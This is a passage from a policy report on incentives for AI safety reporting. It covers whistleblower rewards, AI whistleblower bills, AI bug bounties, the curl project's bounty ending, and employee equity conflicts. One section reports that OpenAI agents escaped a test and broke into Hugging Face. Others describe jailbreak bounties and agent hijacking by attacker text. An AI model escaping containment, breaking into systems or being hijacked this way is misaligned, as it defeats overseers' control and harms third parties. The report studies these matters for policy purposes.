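*Protecting AI Whistleblowers* (Bullock and Arnold, 2025) reports that the SEC has awarded more than $2.2 billion to 444 whistleblowers. The average is about $5 million, but a few very large awards raise it well above what a typical recipient gets. Beri and Baker report that the programme recovered more than $4 billion in penalties between 2010 and 2023. Neither figure shows how much of the whistleblowers' information the SEC would have received without paying for it.

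### Reporting to the company first

Iwasaki's survey suggested that a government reward would draw some employees away from internal channels. Records of real whistleblowers are more reassuring. Among the people Kesselheim's team interviewed, 18 of the 22 who worked for the company they accused had tried to fix the problem internally. The SEC has reported in several years that about four-fifths of the insiders who received awards had first raised the matter internally or believed their supervisors already knew.

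These figures are high, but they don't show that rewards left internal reporting unchanged. The share might have been even higher without rewards, and neither source covers people whose company fixed the problem after they spoke up. In Beri and Baker's sample, where rewards were mostly unavailable, half of the whistleblowers first reported internally and at least 83 per cent eventually reported externally. A convincing test would compare the number of internal reports at the same companies before and after employees became eligible for a reward.

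The SEC has also tried to remove employees' reason to bypass the company. If an employee reports internally and brings the same information to the SEC within 120 days, the SEC treats her report as if it had arrived on the day she reported internally, so she doesn't lose her place to another whistleblower by going to her employer first. The SEC may also pay her a larger share for reporting internally first. Iwasaki's participants had no such rule to reassure them. An AI programme could copy the SEC's rule, though a developer may decide to release a model in much less than 120 days.

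### How large a reward should be

Anthony Heyes and Sandeep Kapur (2009) showed in an economic model that the best policy depends on why people report. Suppose three employees at an AI developer know that it has concealed a test result. The first wants a clear conscience, so a safe reporting channel may be enough. The second wants to prevent harm and will report only if she expects the regulator to act. The third wants money and responds to the size of the award.

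A government should spend its budget on rewards if most insiders resemble the third employee, and on investigators if most resemble the second, because a larger award won't persuade the second employee that anyone will read her report. Many people in Beri and Baker's cases had moral motives, and many doubted that anyone would act, which suggests that investigators matter a great deal. But these people all reported, and the insiders whom a new policy could still persuade may care more about money.

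Yehonatan Givati (2016) modelled how large a whistleblower's reward should be. According to Beri and Baker, he found that the best reward rises with how much the company expects to gain by breaking the law and how much the whistleblower stands to lose by reporting it. Both are likely to be large in AI. A developer could gain a lead over its competitors by skipping a required test, and the employee who reports it may give up a lucrative career in a small industry where many people know each other.

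False reports limit how far the reward should rise. A company has a financial reason to obey the law only if

(p − f) × S > g

where p is the chance that the company pays a fine if it breaks the law, f is the chance that it pays one because of a false report even though it obeyed, S is the fine and g is its gain from breaking the law. A larger reward raises p because more people report real violations, but it may also raise f. The table uses invented figures to show what can happen with a fine of $10 million and a gain of $3 million.

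| Reward | Chance of a fine if guilty | Chance of a fine if innocent | Extra expected fine for breaking the law | What pays the company better |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 1% | $1.9 million | Breaking the law |
| Moderate | 50% | 5% | $4.5 million | Obeying |
| Very large | 70% | 45% | $2.5 million | Breaking the law |

With the very large reward, an innocent company pays so often that it gains little by obeying. False reports weaken a company's reason to obey only if they succeed. A regulator that rejects 10,000 worthless tips has wasted its staff's time but hasn't caused this harm. The more accurately a regulator investigates, therefore, the larger the reward it can safely offer. Accuracy may be hard in AI, where experts can honestly disagree about whether a test was adequate. Ganz and Koch (2026), in *AI Whistleblowing Law*, accordingly recommend that any agency receiving reports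 about AI have technical experts available.

The reward also has to be smaller than the fine. If a whistleblower could earn $1.2 million by reporting a violation that carries a $1 million fine, she and her employer could arrange a violation, pay the fine and split the remaining $200,000.

Beri and Baker suggest giving AI whistleblowers a larger share of fines than the SEC's 10 to 30 per cent, unless the fines are large enough to make that unnecessary. They add that people who already have a strong incentive to find wrongdoing, such as auditors, may not need the full reward. The same could apply to safety evaluators, who are already paid to find problems and report them to their employer, although their salaries don't compensate them for the risk of telling a regulator.

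### What the law offers AI employees

None of the main laws and bills on AI whistleblowing offers a reward. They are meant to make reporting less risky by restricting what an employer can do to the person who reports.

| Law | Status | Reports that the law protects | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Bill before the US Congress in August 2026 | Breaches of federal law involving AI, and specific dangers to the public | None |
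| California's SB 53 | In force since January 2026 | Catastrophic risks and breaches of SB 53 | None |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect in January 2027 | Staff can rely on the state's general law, which covers dangers to public health and safety | None |
| EU Whistleblowing Directive | In force | Breaches of EU law in listed areas | None required |
| SEC programme | In operation | Breaches of US securities law | 10 to 30 per cent of the money collected |

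An employee of an AI developer could therefore earn a reward from the SEC only if the developer had also broken securities law, for instance by misleading investors about its safety test results.

Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, according to Sayidali, Ganz and Koch's *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (2026). The Act would protect employees who reasonably believe that AI poses a "substantial and specific" danger to public safety, public health or national security, even if nobody has broken a law. They could report the danger within the company, to a regulator or to Congress. An employee who proved retaliation could get her job back and twice her lost pay.

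SB 53 sets a higher threshold, protecting safety disclosures only about catastrophic risks, which it defines as those that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or more than $1 billion in damage. It also requires large developers to provide an anonymous internal channel and to update whistleblowers on their reports. Under the EU directive, Ganz and Koch note, recipients must acknowledge a report within seven days and give substantive feedback within three months. Such deadlines address the doubt that anyone will act on a report, which a larger reward wouldn't.

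Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act*, support Grassley's bill but identify several gaps. The bill covers reports of danger only where the company has failed to "appropriately respond", so a company could defend itself by pointing to any response. It leaves out the staff of independent organisations that test models for a developer. It also leaves unclear whether lost pay includes shares. Gitau and colleagues work with AIWI and related groups that campaign for stronger protection, but readers can check these points against the bill's wording.

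The uncertainty about shares matters because they make up much of engineers' pay. Ganz and Koch cite self-reported figures that put median pay for engineers at Anthropic at about $557,000 a year, with 44 to 57 per cent of it in equity. If such an engineer loses her job for a year and a court doubles only her cash pay, she receives between about $480,000 and $620,000, roughly what she lost. If the court also doubles her equity, she receives about $1.1 million.

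Even the larger sum isn't a reward for reporting, because she gets it only if she proves that her employer retaliated. This matters for crowding out because back pay doesn't turn the report itself into a paid act, so it should cast less doubt on her motives than a share of a fine would.

Another gap affects safety staff in particular. Their job is to find and report problems, and courts in some states don't consistently protect what employees say as part of their duties. Ganz and Koch warn that an employer could argue that a safety researcher who raised a concern was "merely doing their job" and so wasn't a whistleblower. Safety staff might then have less protection than an engineer who happens to notice a problem.

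### A share of a fine

Suppose an employee reports that an AI developer has broken a safety law, and the developer pays a $1 million fine, the maximum for each violation under SB 53 and for a first violation under the RAISE Act. If lawmakers adopted the SEC's award percentages, she would receive between $100,000 and $300,000. If they also adopted the SEC's requirement that sanctions exceed $1 million, she would receive nothing.

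For the Anthropic engineer on $557,000, that reward is worth between two and six and a half months' pay. If her report has an even chance of leading to the fine and an even chance of costing her a year's pay, her expected reward is $50,000 to $150,000 and her expected loss is about $280,000. For the expected reward to match the expected loss, the fine would have to be about $1.9 million at the highest reward percentage and about $5.6 million at the lowest. The reward could still persuade someone who was already inclined to report, but it would hardly persuade anyone whose only concern was money.

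Larger fines would allow larger rewards. Gitau and colleagues propose fining companies up to 1 per cent of their worldwide annual revenue for retaliating against a whistleblower. For a developer with revenue of $5 billion, the maximum fine would be $50 million, and a whistleblower's share of 10 to 30 per cent would be $5 million to $15 million. Their proposal doesn't include such a share, though.

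A whistleblower promised a share of any fine gets nothing, however large the share, if the developer has done nothing illegal. Bullock and Arnold describe a company whose own tests show that a new model can plan devastating cyberattacks. Under pressure from competitors, the company releases it with safeguards that staff think are easy to get around, and misrepresents the test results in public. They thought it highly uncertain whether this would be illegal. SB 53, which California passed after they wrote, prohibits materially false statements about catastrophic risk, so the misrepresentation might now lead to a fine. If the company had described the tests honestly and released the model anyway, there might be no violation and therefore no fine.

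The danger standard in Grassley's bill could still protect an employee who reported such a release. A government could also reward her by paying a fixed sum for any report that revealed a serious danger, but officials would have to judge its seriousness without a court's finding. That would make it harder to tell honest mistakes from exaggerated reports.

### OpenAI's agreements and the right to a reward

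A reward can't influence employees who have waived their right to it. In July 2024, whistleblowers asked the SEC to investigate OpenAI's non-disclosure agreements. Reuters' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate alleged restrictive non-disclosure agreements* (2024) reports their claim that the company had made employees waive their federal rights to whistleblower compensation. They asked the SEC to fine OpenAI for each improper agreement. Associated Press' *OpenAI whistleblowers ask SEC to investigate the company's non-disclosure agreements with employees* reports that Grassley, whose office released their letter, said OpenAI's practices appeared to have a "chilling effect" on employees' right to speak up and be paid for it.

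These are allegations, and the SEC doesn't appear to have announced any finding on them. If they are accurate, the agreements would have removed the financial reason to report while leaving the moral one. An employee who cared only about the danger could still have gone to the SEC, but she might have thought that OpenAI would treat a report as hostile, or that the agreement barred her from reporting at all.

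The waiver allegedly removed a payment for speaking out. It is separate from the rule that threatened departing employees' vested equity if they spoke out, which Daniel Kokotajlo refused to accept. Grassley's bill would make any contract that waives its protections unenforceable. Bullock and Arnold think this provision is valuable even though courts might already refuse to enforce such contracts, because the threat of a lawsuit can silence people who would eventually win.

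### The dismissals of October 2026

In July 2026, a group of OpenAI's AI agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. OpenAI asked METR, an independent non-profit that evaluates AI, to investigate. About a month after METR published its report, OpenAI dismissed three members of its safety staff: Tomek Korbak, its technical contact for METR; Mikita Balesni, who had also worked on the investigation; and Jasmine Wang, a programme manager.

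OpenAI says it fired the three researchers for breaking its rules on confidential information, and a spokesperson said the company's investigation had confirmed this (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026). OpenAI later added that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026). It told a reporter that it had found a pattern of misconduct but did not disclose the details (Forlini, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members*, 2026).

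The three dispute this in an open letter to OpenAI's oversight bodies, Korbak, Wang and Balesni's *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. Each has a different account:

- Korbak said OpenAI told him it was firing him for the way he communicated with METR, though talking to METR was his job.
- Wang said the reason she received was that she had accessed an executive's email. She had been given access for recruiting, had asked the IT department to remove it, and opened a sensitive message by accident. She said she told the executive within minutes.
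- Balesni was working with other companies on keeping AI models' reasoning open to monitoring. The letter says he removed sensitive details from documents before sharing them and kept his managers informed.

They also deny having leaked information to the press about OpenAI's latest model.

Much of the dispute is about whether the rules were clear. OpenAI says they were, while the letter describes an unprecedented investigation during which the company was still writing its policies. Both sides could be sincere, since a researcher can believe he is following normal practice while his employer believes he has broken a rule. Outsiders can't tell who is right without seeing the policies and the messages. But a just culture in Reason's sense depends on clear rules, and the three say their former colleagues now have to guess what is allowed.

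Koch and two co-authors (2026) draw a broader conclusion in the opinion article *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves*, arguing that companies can't be trusted to do this. They point out that OpenAI's president had signed a voluntary accord on working with outside evaluators two days before the dismissals. All three help AI whistleblowers for a living or have worked inside a developer, and they rely largely on the researchers' version of events. The timing is suggestive, but it doesn't show why OpenAI acted.

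The new laws may well not have helped the three, even if their account is right. Grassley's bill protects reports within the company and to the government, but METR is neither part of OpenAI nor a regulator, and Bullock and Arnold note that the bill probably wouldn't protect disclosures to watchdog groups. Korbak's statement that talking to METR was his job also raises the question of whether speech that is part of an employee's duties is protected.

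Nobody has suggested that a reward played a part in the case, so the case isn't evidence of crowding out. It may still affect how well a future reward would work. The three say their former colleagues are now afraid to speak, though they have an obvious interest in saying so and no survey confirms it. If they are right, a reward would have to outweigh a greater fear of dismissal than before, as well as the usual loss of goodwill. Korbak and colleagues ask OpenAI for a clear statement of how employees may work with outside safety organisations, which would be much cheaper than a reward.

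## Bug bounties: programme records and surveys of researchers

Unlike whistleblower rewards, bug bounties pay for information that the company wants, so reporting is much less risky. Bounties are the only one of the four incentives that AI developers openly offer for safety work.

### What AI developers pay for

Most bounties cover ordinary security flaws, such as a fault that lets an intruder read customers' data. Safety bounties cover harm that an AI system could cause or assist even if the software around it has no security flaws. Their best-known target is the jailbreak, a way of prompting a model to get past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak works on many different requests.

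Anthropic pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak that draws detailed answers to a set of harmful questions about biology. Under the terms in Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, researchers apply through HackerOne, a company that runs bounty programmes for others, and sign a non-disclosure agreement before getting free access to the model. Anthropic sets each payment at its discretion, according to how detailed and accurate the model's answers are. *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes an earlier Anthropic programme that paid up to $25,000, and the one before that paid up to $15,000.

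OpenAI has a similar programme for biology. In July 2026, it made the programme permanent and doubled the reward for a universal jailbreak to $50,000 (OpenAI, 2026). Applicants still need OpenAI's approval and must sign a non-disclosure agreement. In the previous version, OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026), only the first person to succeed on all five test questions could earn the full reward.

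OpenAI (2026) opened a separate Safety Bug Bounty to the public in March. It excludes jailbreaks and mainly covers AI agents that take harmful actions. For example, OpenAI will pay for a report that an attacker's text can hijack a user's agent and make it leak private information, if the attack works at least half the time.

Google also excludes jailbreaks and alignment issues from its bounty for AI products. According to SecurityWeek, it wants people to report them but doesn't think a bounty is the right way to deal with problems in what a model says. Google said in *Celebrating One Year of AI Bug Bounties at Alphabet* that it planned to give selected researchers grants to study jailbreaks instead. A grant can pay for a researcher's time whether or not she finds anything, so it is more like the payments for turning up that did no harm in Deci's experiments than a bounty is.

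| Programme | What it pays for | Reward | Entry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, model safety | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Up to $35,000 | By application, with non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, biology | Universal jailbreaks on biology | Up to $50,000 | By application, with non-disclosure agreement |
| OpenAI, safety | Mainly harmful actions by agents | From $250 | Public |
| Google, AI products | Security flaws and abuse | Up to $30,000 | Public |
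| OpenAI, ordinary security | Security flaws | Up to $172,000 | Public |

TechRadar's *Google launches AI bug bounties* gives the figure for Google, and Pogorelec's (2026) *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* gives the one for OpenAI's ordinary security programme. OpenAI will therefore pay over three times as much for an exceptional security flaw as for a way to get dangerous biological information out of its models. Staff and outsiders could take this as a sign of OpenAI's priorities, though criminals may also pay well for security flaws, which would push up the price.

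Maximum rewards are a poor guide to what researchers earn. A forum post, *The potential value of AI safety bug bounty programs*, counted only six rewards ever from OpenAI's public safety programme, with an average of $250 over the latest three months. Its author thinks the most likely reason for the low count is that OpenAI's systems are already fairly robust, but few people may know about the programme, or OpenAI may be interpreting its rules narrowly. Outsiders can't tell which explanation is right because OpenAI doesn't publish what it accepts and rejects.

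The author also objects to the rule that an attack must work half the time. An attack that works 10 per cent of the time would earn nothing, but if it reached 20 users, it would have an 88 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The rule makes reports easier for OpenAI's staff to check, but a developer could keep that advantage by requiring a fixed number of successes instead of a success rate.

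### Why people hunt for flaws

For *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty Ecosystem*, Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues (2023) surveyed 159 bug hunters. Money and the chance to learn were the most important benefits, and reputation was among the least important. The worst problems were slow or missing replies and disputes with the company. If reputation matters so little to bug hunters, Bénabou and Tirole's worry that payment makes a good act look greedy should apply less to them than to blood donors. However, people may not like to admit that they want to impress others, and the survey couldn't include anyone whom payment had put off hunting altogether.

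Higher payments seem to bring in only a few more reports. *Hacking for Good* (Sridhar and Ng, 2021) uses HackerOne data to estimate that a 1 per cent increase in bounties raises the number of valid reports by 0.1 to 0.2 per cent, so doubling a bounty would bring in about 7 to 15 per cent more. This fits the idea that researchers care about more than money, but it doesn't show what would happen if a company stopped paying, because the estimate comes from companies that already paid.

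Records from a public contest also suggest that money isn't the only motive. Anthropic invited people to try to break a new safeguard, and HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that 339 participants had more than 300,000 exchanges with the model. Four teams shared $55,000 and everyone else earned nothing. That averages about $162 per participant, which is poor pay for days of skilled work. Some people may have overestimated their chances, but others probably enjoyed the challenge or wanted to help.

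Earnings are just as uneven in ordinary bounties. The curl project, which maintains a free data-transfer program, made 69 payments to 27 people in its first five and a half years of paying for flaws. A few people turned the money down. Five of the 27 received 44 of the payments, and one earned $29,620. A developer that loses its few best bounty hunters could therefore lose most of its useful reports, even if the total number of reports hardly changes.

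Unclear rules can also discourage researchers. Google's security managers admitted to confusion about which AI flaws qualified for a reward, and a researcher who spends two weeks on a flaw that turns out not to qualify has little reason to try again. The forum post suggests that developers publish examples of reports they accepted and rejected, with the dangerous details removed. This might do more to keep good researchers than raising the maximum reward.

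### How curl stopped paying

The curl project is a rare case in which a successful bug bounty ended and the person in charge described what happened next. Its founder, Daniel Stenberg, started paying for reports of security flaws in April 2019 and stopped at the end of January 2026. In *The end of the curl bug-bounty*, he counts 87 confirmed flaws and more than $100,000 in rewards, and says the programme certainly made curl better.

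The programme's main problem was false reports. About 15 per cent of reports described a real vulnerability in the first five and a half years, but the figure fell below 5 per cent in 2025 as people sent in "AI slop", long and plausible reports of vulnerabilities that didn't exist. Three or four members of the security team each spent between half an hour and three hours on every report. That comes to between 10 and 80 person-hours per real vulnerability if 15 per cent of reports are real, and between 30 and 240 if 5 per cent are.

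Stenberg hoped that ending the payments would remove the reason to invent flaws. TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to avalanche of AI slop* quotes the project's official notice, which said a bounty gave people "too strong incentives" to make up problems in bad faith.

| Period | Paid? | Number of reports | Share confirmed as vulnerabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2019 to late 2024 | Yes | 477 in total | 15 per cent |
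| 2025 | Yes | About two a week by July | Below 5 per cent |
| February 2026 | No | Fell substantially | No figure |
| March and April 2026 | No | About double the 2025 rate | 15 to 16 per cent |
| May 2026 | No | More than one a day | No figure, but quality "way higher than ever" |

Fewer than five of every 100 reports the programme received in 2025 were real. By April 2026, when it no longer paid, it was receiving about 200 reports in the time it had taken to receive 100 in 2025, and about 31 of them were real. This suggests that payment had not destroyed people's wish to help, since reports should otherwise have collapsed when it ended. The figures for March and April come from Stenberg's *High-Quality Chaos* (2026), and those for May from *The pressure*.

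But curl's reporters had also gained much better AI tools. Asked why the quality had suddenly improved, Stenberg, posting as bagder, replied, "we changed nothing, the tooling changed". By April, almost every report showed signs of AI assistance. More than 20 other open-source projects, including Firefox and the Linux kernel, told him they were seeing the same trend. Reports to curl would therefore probably have increased whether or not it still paid for them. The new tools could also have hidden a real loss of motivation, because they made flaws so easy to find that even a mildly interested person could report several.

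The project also moved its reporting from HackerOne to GitHub on the day the bounty ended, then returned to HackerOne on 1 March without the rewards. Stenberg (2026) wrote in his weekly email of 12 February that reports had fallen, but that the move might explain the drop. He noted that some slop was still arriving, so money can't have been the only cause of it.

A comparison from before the bounty ended supports the same conclusion. Reports to curl were climbing sharply, but Ruby, Node and Rails, which are also open-source projects that paid bounties through HackerOne, saw no meaningful rise. Stenberg still suspects that money explains much of curl's trouble, but something else must have made curl a more attractive target.

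To isolate crowding out, researchers would need to track the 27 people whom curl used to pay. They could compare how often those people reported flaws before and after the bounty ended, and do the same for similar people at projects that kept paying. Even if curl's former hunters reported fewer flaws, they might only have moved to projects that still offered money, which would be a price effect.

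Paid programmes have also had to adapt to AI-written reports. In July 2026, GitHub divided its bounty into a public and a private scheme (Hale, 2026, *GitHub restructures bug bounty program following flood of AI-generated reports*). Google temporarily stopped accepting reports about its products through its open-source bounty, a freeze that Garland (2026), in *Google's Open-Source Bug Bounty Program Has A Big AI Problem*, links to a flood of poor AI-generated reports. OpenAI instead increased its reward for exceptional findings to $172,000. A company can reasonably restrict reports and raise rewards for exceptional findings at the same time, since a high reward for a rare, proven flaw gives people less reason to send in guesses than a small reward for almost anything.

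### What a bounty does to the staff inside

Bounties can give safety staff information they would struggle to get on their own. In Anthropic's public challenge, one team found a universal jailbreak and another found a borderline one. Anthropic's own evaluators might eventually have found both, but they couldn't easily match the range of ideas that 339 people brought. Outsiders are also free of pressure from launch dates and managers. But they see only what the developer lets them test, so they can't tell the developer whether its staff are hiding problems or whether its release decisions are sound.

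Staff have to spend time checking reports. Stenberg wrote that false reports took a serious mental toll and hampered the team's "will to live". Good reports later proved exhausting too. Stenberg (2026) said in his weekly email that the team received 18 in 24 hours in May 2026, as many as it had once received in two months. He was working more than his usual 50 hours a week, and his wife raised concerns about this for the first time. He said the team could have ignored the reports but felt obliged to deal with them because "we have a conscience".

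The project then stopped accepting vulnerability reports for the whole of July. In a post collected with *curl on OSS-Scanner*, Stenberg recalls that the maintainers felt relief within days and remembered why they enjoyed the work. This is only his account, but it suggests that too many reports can reduce the motivation of the people who receive them. Payment didn't cause this strain, since curl had already stopped paying. A large AI developer can hire more people to sort reports, which curl can't, and can limit the number of reports by accepting only approved applicants. If it instead has its existing evaluators sort them, a bounty that looks cheap could take up much of their research time.

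AI may also reduce the need to pay outsiders to find routine flaws. In November, a free Anthropic service that scans open-source software reported 45 supposed vulnerabilities to curl at once. The curl team confirmed five and classed another 36 as ordinary bugs. People will probably remain more useful for finding flaws that require judging whether a model's behaviour is harmful. Someone still has to check the reports, whether they come from AI or people, and Stenberg has considered leaving the service if it keeps sending such trivial findings.

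A bounty might also make unpaid reporting look foolish. An OpenAI evaluator who finds a universal jailbreak for biology earns her usual salary, while an outsider may earn $50,000 for the same discovery. That is 9 per cent of the salary OpenAI advertised for its head of preparedness, and a larger share of most other employees' salaries. But the evaluator, unlike the outsider, is also paid for months when she finds nothing. There seems to be no evidence on whether safety staff resent bounties, though a developer could ask them.

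In the rules of its ordinary security bounty, Anthropic excludes jailbreaks but invites anyone who finds one to email the company, with no mention of payment. An outsider who sends in a jailbreak as a favour may later learn that approved researchers can earn up to $35,000. She might feel cheated, or apply for the paid programme next time. Anthropic could thank her publicly, with her permission, or offer her a reward afterwards, at little expense and without promising money to everyone.

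### Should employees be eligible?

Employees in other parts of a company may notice flaws that safety staff miss. Rewards for employees' ideas at HCL improved quality without any sign of crowding out, which may be a reason to open bug bounties to employees as well as outsiders. But employees can also create flaws or leave them in place, and they might do so to earn a bounty.

Suppose an engineer notices a hole in a safeguard before a release. She earns nothing extra for fixing it, but she earns $50,000 if she waits and reports it after the release. Suppose there is also a 10 per cent chance that the company discovers what she did and dismisses her, which would cost her $400,000. Her expected loss is $40,000, less than the reward, so she has a financial incentive to wait, and anyone can exploit the hole in the meantime. If the reward were $2,000, her expected loss would far exceed it. Most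 engineers would presumably fix the hole anyway, but a company has no reason to give them an incentive to wait.

Barring employees from bounties doesn't remove the temptation completely, because an engineer could tell a friend about a flaw and split the outside bounty. In 2022, HackerOne dismissed an employee who had claimed bounties for himself using flaws that researchers had reported in confidence. A developer should therefore keep a record of the flaws its staff know about and check it before paying an outsider a large sum for one.

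The exclusion should be strictest for people who build or test the system. They have the best opportunity to delay a report, and a payment per flaw would draw them away from work that nobody can count. A modest award after the event carries much less risk when an employee comes across a flaw in something she didn't work on. The award shouldn't depend on how long the flaw went unnoticed or whether the model had already gone on sale, since either condition would reward her for waiting. As with paid incident reporting, the company also needs to make sure that one person's award doesn't make her colleagues lose theirs.

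### Do confidentiality terms buy silence?

Researchers in Anthropic's model safety programme are allowed to say that it exists and that they take part in it, but they need the company's consent to disclose any jailbreak, even a fixed one, or any information about the safeguards or models they tested. By contrast, Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws supports researchers' right to publish what they find once they have agreed the timing. For flaws that the company finds in other organisations' software, its *Updating our coordinated vulnerability disclosure policy timelines* (2026) shortened the usual wait before disclosure from 90 days to 30 for serious flaws and 45 for the rest.

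Some of this difference is justified. A company can often fix a software fault completely, and publishing the details afterwards helps others avoid the same mistake. A jailbreak may exploit a weakness that takes a long time to fix, and publishing the method could help someone seeking information about biological weapons. Anthropic's draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks reflects the risk of publication. One of its four measures is how easily an attacker could obtain the method, and a jailbreak that a trusted reporter keeps confidential gets the lowest score on that measure.

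But the danger of publishing a method doesn't justify secrecy about everything else. Once a flaw had been fixed, a researcher could reveal when she broke the safeguard, how serious the flaw was and how long the company took to fix it, without helping an attacker much. These facts would help regulators, customers and the company's own safety staff. Anthropic's terms forbid her to publish even these without permission, so in this respect the company is paying for silence that safety doesn't require. This judgement is based on the wording of the terms, which doesn't show that Anthropic has refused a reasonable request or intends to hide failures.

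Money is also only part of what researchers get in return. They sign before they start looking, so someone who finds nothing gives up the same freedom as someone who earns $35,000, in exchange for access to the model and a chance of a reward. Researchers who value their independence more can stay out and publish. If they do, this selection effect may mean that the developer hears least from its sharpest critics.

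People who publish independently face a different problem, because readers may not be able to tell whether a disputed claim is true. The journalist Kovacs reports that after a researcher publicly claimed to have defeated the safeguards of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, the company replied that some of the outputs hadn't come from that model and that the rest contained only general information. An outside body that checked such claims in private and published its verdict could protect the dangerous details without leaving the company to settle the dispute.

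The curl project shows how open a programme can be when the flaws are less dangerous. Stenberg wants the team to publish every report, including the false ones, once it has dealt with them, and since October 2026 the project has handled all but the most serious flaws in public from the start. An AI developer couldn't be this open about flaws involving biology, but it could publish how many reports it received and accepted, how much it paid and how long each repair took, and let researchers confirm or dispute the figures for their own reports.

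## Equity: company data and cases from AI developers

A safety researcher at an AI company may have most of her savings in its shares. If her warning delays a product and the share price falls, she loses money even if nobody retaliates against her. This is a conflict of interest rather than crowding out. An outside researcher who dislikes the terms of the company's bug bounty can decline to take part without losing anything.

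### Stock options at companies accused of fraud

The closest data from other industries concern accounting fraud. Overstating profits usually keeps a company's share price too high, so an employee who exposes the fraud will probably reduce the value of any stock options she holds (rights to buy shares at a fixed price). In *Rank and file employees and the discovery of misreporting*, Call, Kedia and Rajgopal (2016) examined whether options discourage ordinary employees from speaking up.

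A Columbia Business School study used 784 shareholder lawsuits that accused 663 American companies of misreporting between 1996 and 2011. It compared these companies with all the unaccused companies in a database of executive pay, according to Athens CEO's *New Research from Columbia Business School Explains Why There Are So Few* (2016). Posner (2016) gives the average size of the option grants to ordinary employees.

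| Companies | Options granted, as a percentage of all the company's shares |
|---|---|
| Accused, before the alleged misreporting | 2.17 |
| Accused, during it | 2.49 |
| Accused, after it became public | 1.67 |
| Not accused | 1.62 |

The accused companies granted more options than other companies while they were allegedly misreporting, as managers would if they wanted to buy silence. But by these averages, nearly two-thirds of that gap existed before the alleged misreporting began.

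Comparing the accused companies with each other is more relevant to whether employees speak up. Option grants during the misreporting averaged 1.37 per cent of shares at companies where an employee blew the whistle and 2.44 per cent, or 78 per cent more, where nobody did. (Both figures are below the overall 2.49 per cent, so they presumably cover a smaller set of cases.) The options employees had already built up differed in the same way, averaging 3.47 per cent of shares where someone blew the whistle and 6.14 per cent where nobody did.

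Other differences between the companies could explain this. Call and his co-authors found that companies with an arrogant culture were more likely both to misreport and to pay in shares, and such companies may also frighten their staff into silence. Companies may also pay in options when employees are too optimistic about the business, and optimistic employees are less likely to suspect fraud. Buying silence with options would also be expensive, because most employees who receive them know of no fraud to report.

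Sloan (2016), in a published discussion of the study, called its evidence largely circumstantial and puzzling in several respects. Call and his co-authors also described it as circumstantial, because they couldn't observe why employees stayed silent. Rajgopal made a stronger claim to the press, saying that even a small increase in such incentives can make employees less likely to report.

Holderness, Huffman and Lewis-Western (2019), in *Rank and File Equity Compensation and Earnings Management*, found that companies did more to make their profits look better when ordinary employees received more options. The companies did this through real business decisions, such as delaying spending, rather than accounting entries. Neither a shortage of cash nor an overvalued share price explained the link, which was weaker where monitoring was more intense. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Rank and File Equity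 Compensation Affects Earnings Management* (2019) suggests that monitors examine the quality of financial reports more closely where staff hold a lot of equity.

The equivalent at an AI developer would be a team that shortens a test to keep a launch date and then reports the results truthfully. A reviewer who checked only the results would not notice that the test had been shortened.

AI developers give shares to nearly all employees as ordinary pay, so a large grant is not a sign that a developer is hiding something. The finding about whistleblowers applies better to AI developers, but a safety warning may affect the share price differently from the exposure of a fraud. Exposing false profits is likely to lower a share price that depends on them, whereas a warning about a model may leave the price unchanged, or even raise it if investors take the danger as a sign of how capable the model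 is.

### Employees who could sell first

The effect of a stake may also depend on when the employee can sell it. *How stock options influence whistleblowing intentions* (Scheetz, Wall and Wilson) asked 211 participants whether they would report a fraud, and varied how soon their options vested and whether the options were worth anything at the current share price.

Among people whose options were about to vest, those with valuable options were more willing to report than those with worthless ones. The reverse was true among people whose options vested much later. If a financial stake simply discouraged reporting, people with valuable options about to vest should have been especially reluctant to report.

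Scheetz and colleagues think people with something to lose want to stop a fraud before it ruins the company. Their data also suggest a less flattering reason for reporting, because half of the employees who held options said that after discovering the fraud they would sell their stock if they could. Selling would be illegal insider trading, but it would let them report without losing money. These results come from a draft under revision and concern only what people said they would do.

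Rose, Brink and Norman (2018), in *The Effects of Compensation Structures and Monetary Rewards on Managers’ Decisions*, found that managers were more willing to report if their shares came with restrictions on selling, at least when a large reward was available. People who have to keep their shares for years have a reason to fix problems that would eventually damage the company. Long holding periods could therefore be useful at an AI developer, but only for dangers that would hurt the company itself. If most of the harm from a dangerous model would fall on other people, long-term shareholders have little financial reason to prevent it.

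### Kokotajlo and Coxon

Two AI researchers are known to have put their own equity at risk. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 with vested equity worth nearly $2 million. He refused to sign a lifelong agreement not to criticise the company, which he had to do to be sure of keeping the equity. Sayidali and colleagues recount that OpenAI backed down after press coverage and that the law gave him little protection. That June, he and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter calling for a "right to warn" about advanced AI. According to the Institute for Law & AI, the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements helped persuade lawmakers that AI whistleblowers needed their own law, which led to Grassley's bill.

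Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, warning that the people building AI believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Axios' *Anthropic whistleblower gave up his equity to leave the company* reports that his first shares would have vested two months later. He told Axios he no longer had anything to gain by "juicing up Anthropic's valuation". He said he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to stay ahead of competitors, but feared the pressure to race would force it to cut corners.

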